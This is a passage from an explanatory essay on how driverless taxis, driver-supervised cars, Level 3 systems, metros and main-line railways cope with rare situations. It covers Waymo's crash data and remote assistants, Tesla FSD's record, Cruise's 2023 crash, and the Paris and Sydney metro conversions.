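An independent study by IIHS, a research body that insurers fund, found an effect in the same direction, but smaller. Its researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, and judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's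 rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower overall, close to the company's own figure.

Critics object that the comparison leaves a lot out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that Waymo's cars didn't use freeways during the IIHS study, and that human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes there. Excluding freeways for both Waymo and human drivers keeps the comparison fair but limits the result to city streets. Waymo's data also include almost no driving in snow, and its researchers can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages. The human rate also includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so Waymo has shown that its cars do better than the average driver, which is an easier standard than a sober and attentive one.

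Another objection is that many robotaxis are empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Hubbard found that Waymo's taxis have no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California. The effect is real but can't explain most of the gap. Waymo had 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians where 93 were expected, a 93% reduction, and having a passenger in the taxi hardly changes the danger to pedestrians. Waymo also points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

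Deaths are the largest gap in the evidence. Waymo doesn't report them separately because it has driven too few miles for a reliable comparison. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo has driven 271 million miles, but at least one person has died in a crash that involved one of its cars, when a speeding car ran into a line of stopped traffic in San Francisco in January 2025. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, which Waymo should reach in 2027 at its present pace. Even then the comparison would be rough, because both figures use the death rate on all American roads and Waymo drives mostly in cities.

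### Maps, safe stops and remote assistants

Waymo limits rare situations first by choosing where it drives. It maps a city in detail, then tests there with a specialist behind the wheel. Next it carries employees in cars with nobody at the wheel, then people on a waiting list, and finally anyone with the app. Houston went from the waiting list to open access in six months, from February to August 2026. Waymo also expands its service area within a city gradually. In October 2026 it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five regions (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

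If a car can't continue, it stops, preferably at the side of the road. It can also send a question to a remote assistant. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), assistants respond to requests from a car's software, for instance to confirm whether a lane is closed, but don't watch the cars continuously. The software can use or reject their answers, and they cannot steer, brake or accelerate. Waymo told Congress that only its Event Response Team, a US-based group that deals with crashes and emergency services, could move a stopped vehicle (reported in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026)).

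In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* reports that China long required about one for every three, and takes the Waymo ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. That is true of the driving, but the ratio doesn't show how many requests for help the cars send. Seventy people working round the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, which is at most 106 seconds of help for each of 400,000 weekly rides. If a typical answer takes 30 seconds, the staff could handle up to three or four requests per ride, or one every three miles, though the true figure could be a hundredth of that.

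Only the companies know how often remote assistants step in. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles, and all seven refused to say. It also found that about half of Waymo's assistants work abroad, with a local driving licence rather than an American one. Markey's staff also worried about connection delays, which average 150 milliseconds one way for Waymo's American centres and 250 for the Philippines. These delays seem a minor problem for assistants whose job is to answer questions. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene, about a hundred times as long as the delay.

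### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman regards remote assistants as indispensable, because people have common sense about novel situations and machine-learning systems, in his view, have none. Using assistants is safe, he argues, only if four conditions hold:

1. The car has to know when to ask for help.
2. The assistant has to understand the scene, including what happened before the request. A person lying in the road may have tripped, or the car may have hit them.
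3. The assistant needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to solve the problem.
4. The company has to keep the assistants' own mistakes rare, through training and monitoring, because the car usually can't detect them. A car that asks whether a light is red cannot tell that the answer is wrong.

A rescue works only if all four conditions hold at once, which makes a high h in the failure formula hard to reach. If each held in 95% of the cases where a car was about to fail, independently of the others, h would be only 0.81. For h to reach 0.99, each would have to hold in about 99.75% of cases.

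### School buses in Austin

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars began driving past such buses in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo described the first cause, a software update, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The update, dated 20 August, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as in the way and drove on.

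Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. The company then formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, listing 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It told regulators that the new software was better than human drivers at this task. But according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district counted five more incidents in November after the update and asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at the start and end of the day. By mid-January the district's total was 24, School Transportation News reported.

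The district also tried to help Waymo train its cars on school buses, and *Wired* reported in March 2026 that this hadn't worked. Koopman cites the case as an example of failed retraining and speculates that end-to-end learning is to blame. That isn't needed to explain the August fault, which Waymo traced to a conflict between two aims in the software.

One of the January incidents involved a remote assistant. On the morning of the 12th, an empty Waymo approached a school bus from the opposite direction on East Oltorf Street, an undivided five-lane road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent the assistant, who was in Michigan, the question "is this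 a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus with the arms still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, one of them following the Waymo. Nobody was hurt.

The car had met Koopman's first condition by asking the assistant while it was safely stationary. The assistant gave the wrong answer and the software accepted it, although Waymo says the software can reject bad advice. Markey's staff asked whether the assistant had an American licence or was seeing an out-of-date picture, but the NTSB has not yet established why the answer was wrong. The assistant was in Michigan, so working from abroad wasn't the reason.

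The failure formula misses this kind of error because it assumes a fallback can only reduce failures. Suppose a car asks a remote assistant for help with 1,000 buses and would have handled 950 correctly on its own. An assistant who is wrong 2% of the time cuts the failures from 50 to 20. If the car improves and would have handled 990 correctly, the same assistant raises the failures from 10 to 20. As the software gets better, a company has to improve its assistants too, or let the cars ask less often.

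On 25 March 2026 a Waymo passed another stopped school bus in Austin, which the NTSB is also investigating (Audacy, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since that month (St-Pierre (2026), *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of the period and police don't cite every violation. On 6 November NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 of the cars, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the November 2025 fix (Claims Journal (2026), *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*). NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, and opening a query does not mean it has found Waymo at fault.

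School buses are common, so these failures are weak evidence about rare situations, but they are good evidence about repair. A developer should be able to fix a common failure quickly when its engineers are working on it and the buses' owners are helping, but Waymo took at least four months. The unseen share u in the failure formula falls only if each encounter leads to a repair that works.

### When a whole city needs help at once

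On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm first. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and cars waited at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

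A calculation with made-up but plausible numbers illustrates how quickly this can happen. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can give 140 a minute. On a normal day, 3,000 cars each ask once an hour, so the assistants receive 50 requests a minute and are idle most of the time. Now suppose 800 cars in the blacked-out city each need an answer after every two minutes of driving, while the other 2,200 carry on as usual. The assistants can give those 800 cars about 103 answers a minute, so each car gets one roughly every eight minutes and spends about six of those minutes stopped, blocking a junction.

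Doubling the staff would cut the wait to a little over a minute. Having the cars request help a fifth as often would remove nearly all of it. Waymo chose something like the second option, saying it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The drawback is that the cars then handle more of the unusual cases without human help, which the assistants were there to avoid.

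The ordinary staffing ratio works only because cars usually get into difficulty at different times. Power cuts, floods and earthquakes produce many unfamiliar situations at once and use up the fallback, so h falls just as u + ν rises. A failure rate averaged over normal days will then be too low. Koopman wants operators to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before they experience one. Stopping is also less safe in these conditions, because a stopped car may block a junction that a fire engine needs.

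### Cruise

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, was Waymo's main American rival until 2023. It ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said remote staff assisted its cars 2% to 4% of the time.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car then moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

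This crash is a much better example of a rare situation than the school buses. Few cars hit a pedestrian whom another car has just thrown in front of them, and the first impact was probably hard to avoid. The worst part came from the car's fallback of pulling over, which is usually the safest response for a damaged car but was the most dangerous one here. The software detected nothing unusual about the manoeuvre, so the car did not contact a remote assistant before it moved, and no assistant could have stopped it.

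A Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but the sequence of events was safer. According to the NTSB, the car braked, hit the child and stopped in its lane. An assistant called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries.

Cruise might have survived the crash itself. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, Vogt resigned, and the company later admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending about $10 billion, and Cruise never reopened its driverless service. The rare event had exposed a flaw that Cruise fixed with a software update within weeks, but by then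 regulators and the public had lost confidence in the company. How much risk people tolerate depends on whether they trust the operator to report its failures.

### Whether the helpers are temporary

Waymo's rate of injury crashes is well below the human rate in its chosen cities, so rare situations have not prevented autonomy there. They did delay it, by 25 years counting from the 1995 drive or 11 counting from Google's project. The delay also seems shorter for each new place. Waymo needed five years to open its first five cities and then opened nine more by September 2026. That would be hard to explain if the cars had to learn each city's rare situations from scratch, so most of what they learned in Phoenix must carry over to Houston, though Waymo has published crash comparisons for only five areas so far. Denver, which opened in September, will soon test whether it also carries over to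 snow.

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 82% in both March and June 2026, but three months is too short to tell whether it has levelled off, and Waymo's territory grew in the meantime. Nearly half of the remaining crashes are front-to-rear collisions, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. A car can do only so much to avoid being hit from behind, so more experience of rare situations wouldn't remove those crashes.

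All of this describes cars that have remote assistants. Koopman thinks the industry "has already admitted defeat" on the long tail of rare situations by relying on remote staff, and that safe operation without them is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Waymo replies that remote assistance was part of the design from the beginning and has helped the company grow safely. Both statements can be true, but neither establishes whether the cars need less help than they used to.

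Waymo's continued use of remote assistants is weak evidence of a cap on autonomy. They work under two minutes per ride and cost far less than a driver, so Waymo has little reason to remove them even if its cars rarely need them. Waymo reportedly plans a fleet of 20,000 cars, which would need about 470 assistants on duty at the February ratio. A better test would be the number of requests for help per thousand miles in one unchanging part of Phoenix, year by year since 2020. A steady fall would suggest that full autonomy there is only delayed, while a flat rate would suggest that the need for help on those streets is permanent. Waymo presumably has those numbers, but it declined to give Markey's office even the current one.

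## Driver-supervised cars: automation everywhere, with a person watching

Waymo kept its cars to a few mapped districts until they could drive there with nobody at the wheel, and then added more districts. Tesla instead sold software that works on almost any road, made the driver responsible for watching it, and planned to remove the driver once the software was good enough. In SAE's terms, Tesla started at Level 2 with a very wide operating domain.

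This route gathers driving experience at low cost to the company, because customers buy the cars and do the supervising. *Article 39*, Tesla's filing for European approval, reports more than 6.5 billion miles driven with its software on, about 24 times Waymo's driverless total. That ratio overstates Tesla's advantage, since a supervising driver often takes over before anyone can see what the software would have done. Under the power law for the unseen share u, 24 times the experience cuts u about fivefold if β is 2 and roughly halves it if β is 1.25. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in January 2026 that safe driving without supervision would take about 10 billion miles of training data, because reality has "a super long tail of complexity".

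### From Autopilot to driverless taxis

In October 2015 Tesla released Autopilot, which kept a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front, mainly on motorways. A year later the company announced that every new Tesla had the hardware for full self-driving, and began selling that feature in advance. A small group of customers received a version for city streets in October 2020, and every North American buyer could use it from November 2022. In 2024 Tesla replaced most of the hand-written driving rules with a neural network trained on human driving. It now calls the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, though it is a Level 2 system.

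Tesla's taxis began carrying invited passengers in Austin on 22 June 2025, each with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. The company removed these employees from some cars in January 2026. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported that by August the whole Austin fleet appeared to run without them. In early December 2026, Tesla's software had several arrangements for human help.

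| Use | Where | Who watches or helps |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Parts of eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida | Remote staff |
| Taxis with a driver | San Francisco Bay Area | An employee at the wheel |
| Customers' cars, supervised | North America, parts of Europe and a few other markets | The owner, all the time |
| Customers' cars, unsupervised | Nowhere yet | Not applicable |

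About 1.7 million customers pay for FSD, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a report on Tesla's shareholder meeting of 3 December. The driverless fleet has more than 1,300 cars, so fewer than one in a thousand of the cars running Tesla's self-driving software have no person watching from inside.

Some of the taxis are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. At the shareholder meeting, Musk promised to sell "a few" to the public that month. *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that Tesla's staff currently move stuck cars remotely, and that the software to let an owner do this is unfinished. A privately owned Cybercab would therefore still depend on Tesla to move it when it got stuck. Tesla's remote staff also have more control than Waymo's ordinary assistants, who cannot steer.

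Tesla's driverless mileage has grown quickly. The total was 380,000 miles in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*), passed 1 million in early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*) and reached about 2 million by the end of that month (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割"旧故事"，马斯克回应"FSD入华"*). On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous miles", which Kothari notes may include supervised ones (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). The total could also be entirely driverless, since an extra eight million miles in nine weeks is about 100 a day for each of 1,300 cars, which a busy taxi can manage.

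Tesla reports no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists from 22 January to 18 October 2026, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). The cars had driven roughly 3 million driverless miles by then. Over that distance, human drivers in Waymo's cities would have had about 11 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about two. The absence of injuries therefore suggests that Tesla's cars are safer than the average human driver, provided Tesla counts crashes as Waymo does, regardless of who caused them. It isn't enough to tell whether they are as safe as Waymo's cars, which would have had about a one in eight chance of no injury crashes over the same distance.

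Minor crashes look worse. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) counts 14 crashes that Tesla had reported to regulators over an estimated 800,000 miles, many with a monitor aboard. It compares that rate, about one crash per 57,000 miles, with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers. The true gap is smaller than ninefold because companies must report small bumps that most drivers would never mention to the police.

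### A decade of predictions

Musk has forecast full autonomy within a year or two almost every year since 2015.

| Date | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Cars still needed a driver |
| October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without a touch by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not do it |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020; about 1,300 in December 2026 |
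| July 2020 | Basic functions of Level 5 complete that year | A Level 2 test version for a few customers |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy that year | Customers still had to supervise |
| January 2025 | Unsupervised paid service in Austin in June | Service opened in June with monitors aboard |
| April 2025 | Millions of Teslas fully autonomous in the second half of 2026 | About 1,300 taxis by December 2026 |
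| July 2025 | Driverless rides for perhaps half the US population by the end of the year | Two areas, both with employees aboard |
| January 2026 | Dozens of major cities by the end of the year | Eight metropolitan areas by early December |

He has occasionally been right. Cybercab production began in April 2026, as he had forecast that January, though slowly. In the latest forecast, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, expects unsupervised driving in customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, notes that this will exclude cars with Hardware 3, an older computer that Tesla has acknowledged cannot support it. Some owners of those cars had already paid for the feature. A company that sells the hardware first commits to sensors and computers before it knows what unsupervised driving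 requires.

The record of missed dates is consistent with a long tail, since a car that handles most trips looks nearly finished. Musk understood how reliable the car had to be, explaining in 2017 that one that worked 99.9% of the time would not let anyone sleep at the wheel. But he also had cars to sell and investors to reassure, so the missed dates are better evidence about developers' forecasts than about how fast the software improved.

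### Miles between interventions

An intervention, or disengagement, happens when the supervising driver takes over. Miles per intervention looks like the ideal measure of progress, but Tesla doesn't publish it for customers' cars. California requires annual reports from companies that test automated driving at Level 3 or above, but Tesla doesn't have to file them for FSD because it is Level 2. Outsiders have tried to measure it themselves. AMCI Testing, a vehicle-testing firm, drove more than 1,000 miles with FSD in 2024 and counted every intervention. The FSD Community Tracker collects reports from owners and separates out "critical" interventions, which the owner thinks prevented danger.

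| Cars and period | Basis | Miles per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla prototypes, late 2016 | California filing | 3 |
| Google, 2014–15 | California filing | About 1,240 |
| Waymo, 2020 | California filing | About 30,000 |
| Waymo, 2021 | California filing | About 8,000 |
| Waymo, 2023 | California filing | About 17,000 |
| Tesla FSD, 2024 | AMCI Testing, all interventions | 13 |
| Tesla FSD, 2024 to early 2025 | Community Tracker, critical only | A few hundred |

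The two figures for FSD differ more than tenfold, though they cover similar software, mostly because AMCI counted every intervention. Owners who report to a tracker are also enthusiasts, who may choose easier roads or be more forgiving. The tracker's early figures for version 14, from late 2025, ran into the thousands of miles but varied widely because they were based on so little driving.

Even official figures can mislead. Waymo's reported miles per disengagement fell by almost three-quarters between 2020 and 2021, when the company was moving much of its testing into San Francisco. The drop almost certainly came from the city's harder streets rather than from worse driving.

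When a driver takes over, the car might not have crashed anyway. For its first California report, Google replayed 69 safety-related interventions in a simulator and found that the car would have hit something in 13 of them, counting traffic cones. The ratio will differ for other cars and drivers. For example, if one critical intervention in 20 prevents a crash, a car with 500 miles between critical interventions would crash every 10,000 miles without its driver. That is about 50 times as often as human drivers have police-reported crashes.

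The measure can also improve without the car driving any better. A driver who learns where the software fails will switch it off before reaching those places, and a driver who trusts it will let more mistakes pass.

Tesla's European filing uses a different measure, the share of set tasks that the car passed on fixed routes in six cities. The car passed 99.9% of tests of giving way to cyclists and 98.9% of 6,974 tests at roundabouts. At that rate, someone who drives through four roundabouts a day would see a failure about every three weeks, though Tesla recorded no safety-critical events. 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026) reports Tesla's claim that version 15, released in North America from 21 November, is 25 times better than its predecessor in critical safety situations. That would be a gain of 1.4 nines in a single update, but the failure rate of either version can't be worked out from the ratio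 alone.

### What the supervising driver adds

In the failure formula, h is the share of failures that a fallback catches, and in these cars the fallback is the supervising driver. Tesla argues in its filing that judging FSD only by its own manoeuvres would mischaracterise it, because the driver's ability to take over is part of the safety design. That is reasonable for a Level 2 product, but it means Tesla's crash statistics measure the car and driver together, not how the car would perform alone.

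Even with a driver supervising, how much FSD reduces crashes depends on the comparison. Tesla told shareholders that cars using FSD have major crashes at one-ninth of the American average rate. Compared with Teslas that people drive themselves with active safety features on, the rate is 40% to 69% lower, depending on the type of road, according to the filing. Much of the ninefold difference therefore comes from comparing new Teslas with the average American car. Tesla also concedes that it could not control for weather, traffic, darkness or the difficulty of the route, and drivers may switch FSD on when the driving is easy.

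*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of Tesla, counts 950 airbag crashes in Teslas using driver assistance from January to September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Tesla reports that FSD subscriptions grew 56% in the year to June. The crash rate per mile could have stayed level only if each subscriber, on average, also used the software about 70% more. Some rise in the rate would be expected anyway, because owners now use FSD more on city streets, where driving is harder.

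Bainbridge's warning that people are poor monitors of reliable machines applies to these drivers, who have far less training than pilots. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in an investigation of Autopilot that it closed in 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. An IIHS study of 14 people who drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot recorded 3,858 warnings to pay attention. The drivers soon learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but they also began doing other things at the wheel more often.

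Tesla's evidence is more favourable. Of 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America, only 2.5% came within seven seconds after the car's monitor had warned the driver. That is still almost 13 million lane changes. An eye-tracking camera also can't tell whether a driver who is facing the road is thinking about it.

Better software can make drivers less attentive. Suppose a driver has to intervene every 500 miles and, while alert, fails to do so one time in 100. That gives a crash every 50,000 miles. If the software improves until the driver has to intervene only every 50,000 miles, but the driver is now bored and fails one time in three, there is a crash every 150,000 miles. Crashes are only three times rarer, even though the software needs help 100 times less often.

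### Level 3 cars

Level 3 seems to solve this problem by letting the driver look away until the car asks for help. Several carmakers have tried it.

| System | Approval or launch | Top speed | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audi Traffic Jam Pilot | Announced 2017 | 60 km/h | Motorway jams |
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Japan, 2020 | 50 km/h | Congested expressways |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | Germany, 2021; Nevada and California, 2023 | 60 km/h at first, 95 km/h in Germany from 2025 | Mapped motorways, daylight, clear weather, a car ahead |
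| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Germany, 2024 | 60 km/h | Motorways, including at night |

Few people could buy these systems, and the makers have withdrawn some of them. Audi gave up in 2020 without ever switching its system on for customers. Honda leased only 100 cars. In January 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, which the newspaper *Handelsblatt* attributed to weak demand and high costs. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Stellantis, the owner of Fiat and Jeep, had shelved its system for similar reasons. By contrast, China approved two models for trials in December 2025, one limited to 50 km/h and the other to 80 km/h.

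The limits on these systems come largely from the need to hand control back to the driver. The United Nations regulation that covers them gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins to stop itself. In that time a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, the regulation's maximum since 2023. The car must either detect trouble that far ahead or handle it alone until the driver responds.

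Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take over, but not all. Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in non-emergency simulator drives and recorded times from about 2 to 26 seconds, with longer averages when drivers were reading. Steering steadily again takes longer, about 40 seconds in a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues.

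A Level 3 car must therefore be able to drive unaided for some seconds and stop safely if the driver doesn't take over, which is much of what a Level 4 car must do. In return, its owner can watch a film, but only in conditions such as a traffic jam on a dry day. Level 2 systems work at higher speeds on more roads, cost less to build, and leave legal responsibility mainly with the driver. Rare situations help explain why Level 3 cars can drive themselves in so few conditions, but their weak sales also reflect a poor deal for buyers and makers.

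### Comparing the two routes

Waymo and Tesla are a rough natural experiment. Waymo took 11 years to open a driverless service to the public. Tesla took a little over 10 years from launching Autopilot to offering its first rides without a monitor, although it started later and could use better machine learning. Kothari calls Tesla's growth substantially faster because Waymo needed a decade to cover its first 10 million autonomous miles, but most of those were test miles with a specialist at the wheel, and Tesla's customers had supervised billions of miles before its driverless count began.

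Tesla removed the driver only inside marked areas and with remote staff on call, much as Waymo does. Billions of supervised miles evidently weren't enough to let the company go driverless everywhere at once. Alternatively, Tesla may have excellent software but be starting small out of caution, since it, rather than the owner, is responsible for a crash in a driverless car. Local law matters too. Kothari notes that Texas and Florida restrict driverless cars less than other states do.

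The experiment cannot show which route is better, because the companies differ in many other ways. Waymo's cars use lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on eight cameras and a computer cheap enough to install in every car it sells. Cruise took a route similar to Waymo's and failed, so companies on similar routes can fare very differently.

Austin and Houston allow a fairer comparison, since both companies now run driverless taxis there on similar streets and in the same weather. But Waymo has only about seven injury crashes per 10 million miles, so each company would have to drive nearly 60 million miles before a 50% difference in their injury crash rates was likely to stand out from chance.

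## Driverless trains and mine trucks: removing the variety

Metro trains have run without drivers since 1981, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) from UITP, the international association of public transport. Waymo opened its taxis to the public 39 years later. The computers on those trains never had to interpret a road worker's stop sign or a school bus, because the builders had kept such things off the track. Mining companies similarly changed the surroundings to suit the huge trucks that carry rock out of open pits, and those trucks began running commercially without drivers in 2008. Waymo and Tesla are instead trying to build cars that cope with the streets as they are.

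### The grades of train automation

Railways use an international scale, the grades of automation (GoA). *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, sets out the duties at each grade.

| Grade | Accelerating and braking | Avoiding people and obstacles on the track | Doors | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
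| GoA 1 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA 3 | System | System | Staff on board, or system | Staff on board |
| GoA 4 | System | System | System | System, staff in a control centre, or both |

At all four grades, the signalling sets the route and keeps trains apart. Accelerating and braking were also easy to automate. Trains on London's Victoria line have run automatically between stations since 1968, and Paris added automatic driving to its metro in the decades before 1990. Both cities kept a person in the cab to watch the track, close the doors and deal with trouble.

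The regulator accepts two replacements for the driver's visual check when a train leaves a platform. Either sensors check for obstacles along the whole length of the train and on the track ahead, or station barriers keep people off the track and a check confirms that nothing is caught between barrier and train. Most operators have chosen barriers. In an older UITP count, reported in International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*, 85% of stations on driverless lines had platform doors.

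Barriers work well against a long tail of rare situations because they don't have to recognize each one. A sensor has to detect a drunk, a dropped phone or a dog, and it may fail on something its designers never tested. A closed door stops all of them, including kinds of intruder nobody has thought of. In the failure formula, it reduces both u, the unseen share, and ν, the share of newly created situations, from the first day and without any operating experience.

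### Two lines in Paris

RATP, which runs the Paris metro, designed Line 14 for driverless trains and opened it in 1998. Rail Engineer's *Paris Metro Line 1* lists what such a line needs. The trains have to stop exactly in line with the platform doors, and their cars are open to one another from end to end. Each car has cameras, a loudspeaker link and an alarm that displays the car's camera pictures in the control centre. If a passenger sets off the alarm between stations, the train carries on to the next one, where help can reach it. Engineers can design all of this into a new line from the start.

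Line 1 opened in 1900 and was the busiest line in Paris. Churchill (2012), who ran Line 14 before managing Line 1's conversion to driverless trains, describes the project in *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation*. People getting onto the track and people blocking the train doors caused 72% of the line's delays, and such incidents had become 75% more common across the network in ten years. Platform doors would reduce both, whether or not the trains had drivers.

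Fitting the platform doors was the hardest engineering task. The old platforms could not bear the load, so workers strengthened them at night and closed each station for a weekend while the concrete dried. They then installed 954 half-height doors, according to Railway Technology's *Paris launches driverless trains on Metro Line 1*. Each platform needed its own design.

The platform doors also created a new hazard. A curved platform leaves a gap beside the straight side of a train, and a passenger could now be trapped there between the closed train doors and the closed platform doors. A driver would have checked for this before leaving. RATP put an emergency bar on the track side so that someone in the gap could open the platform doors, and added laser sensors at the worst gaps in Bastille station. The hazard was easy to list because it existed only at known points on certain platforms.

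The first driverless trains carried passengers on 3 November 2011, and RATP phased out the last trains with drivers over roughly the next year. The project took about ten years from the start of the feasibility study, even though the trains' automatic systems came largely from Line 14, where they already worked. It cost €600 million, with €400 million spent on trains, €150 million on control and communications, and the rest on platform doors.

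The line had employed about 250 drivers. RATP moved some to other lines, let others stay until they retired, and retrained others for jobs in the control centre or in stations. It also stationed roving teams every four or five stations to rescue trains in difficulty. The doors don't prevent passengers from fainting or fighting on board, so people still handle those situations. The line is therefore autonomous with a human fallback, which is strong because help is never more than a few stations away.

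### How much of the world's metro is driverless

UITP counted 2,279 km of GoA 4 metro lines in 60 cities at the end of 2023, up from 205 km in 13 cities in 2000. Riyadh's 176 km network (Gulf News, *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros*, 2025) opened after that count, so the total is now at least 2,450 km. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* (2026), a study by RATP's international arm, RATP Dev, quotes a forecast that the total will double by 2030. That would take more than 400 km of new driverless line a year, compared with about 325 km a year between 2020 and 2023.

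The 2,279 km were still only 11% of all metro track, more than forty years after the first driverless line opened. RATP Dev describes driverless operation as increasingly the standard choice for new lines, so much of the remaining 89% is older line that operators would have to convert. UITP's older report advised operators to convert when trains and signals need replacing anyway, when they can recover the investment within a decade. An operator that has just bought trains with cabs therefore has good reason to wait, even if the technology is mature.

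Sydney shows how disruptive a conversion can be. On 30 October 2026 it opened a driverless line to Bankstown along a suburban railway about 130 years old. Inner West Council's *Sydney Metro* records that the 13 km section closed completely in September 2024, so passengers used buses for two years. Rail Express' *Opening of Sydney Metro extension delayed until 2026* lists 28.3 km of new fencing, including 5.8 km between the metro and an adjacent freight line. According to Sydney Metro, the stations between Marrickville and Bankstown needed 360 platform doors and 170 mechanical gap fillers. Sydney Metro partly blamed industrial action for the delay in opening. Xinhua's *New Sydney rail line opens to commuters* (2026) gives the cost of the whole project as A$23 billion, twice the first estimate, but that includes a new line under the city and harbour, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost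 of the conversion alone.

### Main-line railways

Main lines can use similar control technology. Thameslink trains have driven themselves through central London since 2018, with a driver watching. Unattended passenger trains are harder to run on ordinary main lines, mainly because nobody can seal the track. Britain's network has about 10,000 miles of route and around 6,000 level crossings, where the public is allowed to cross the line.

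The Office of Rail and Road does not allow a train to keep running unattended when staff know, or have good reason to suspect, that someone is on the track. In a metro tunnel behind platform doors this is rare. On British main lines people trespass thousands of times a year, and each report would halt any unattended trains nearby. The regulator also wants an evacuation plan for every part of the line that works at least as well as having staff on board. Such a plan is much harder to provide for a rural cutting in the snow than for a tunnel 500 metres from a station.

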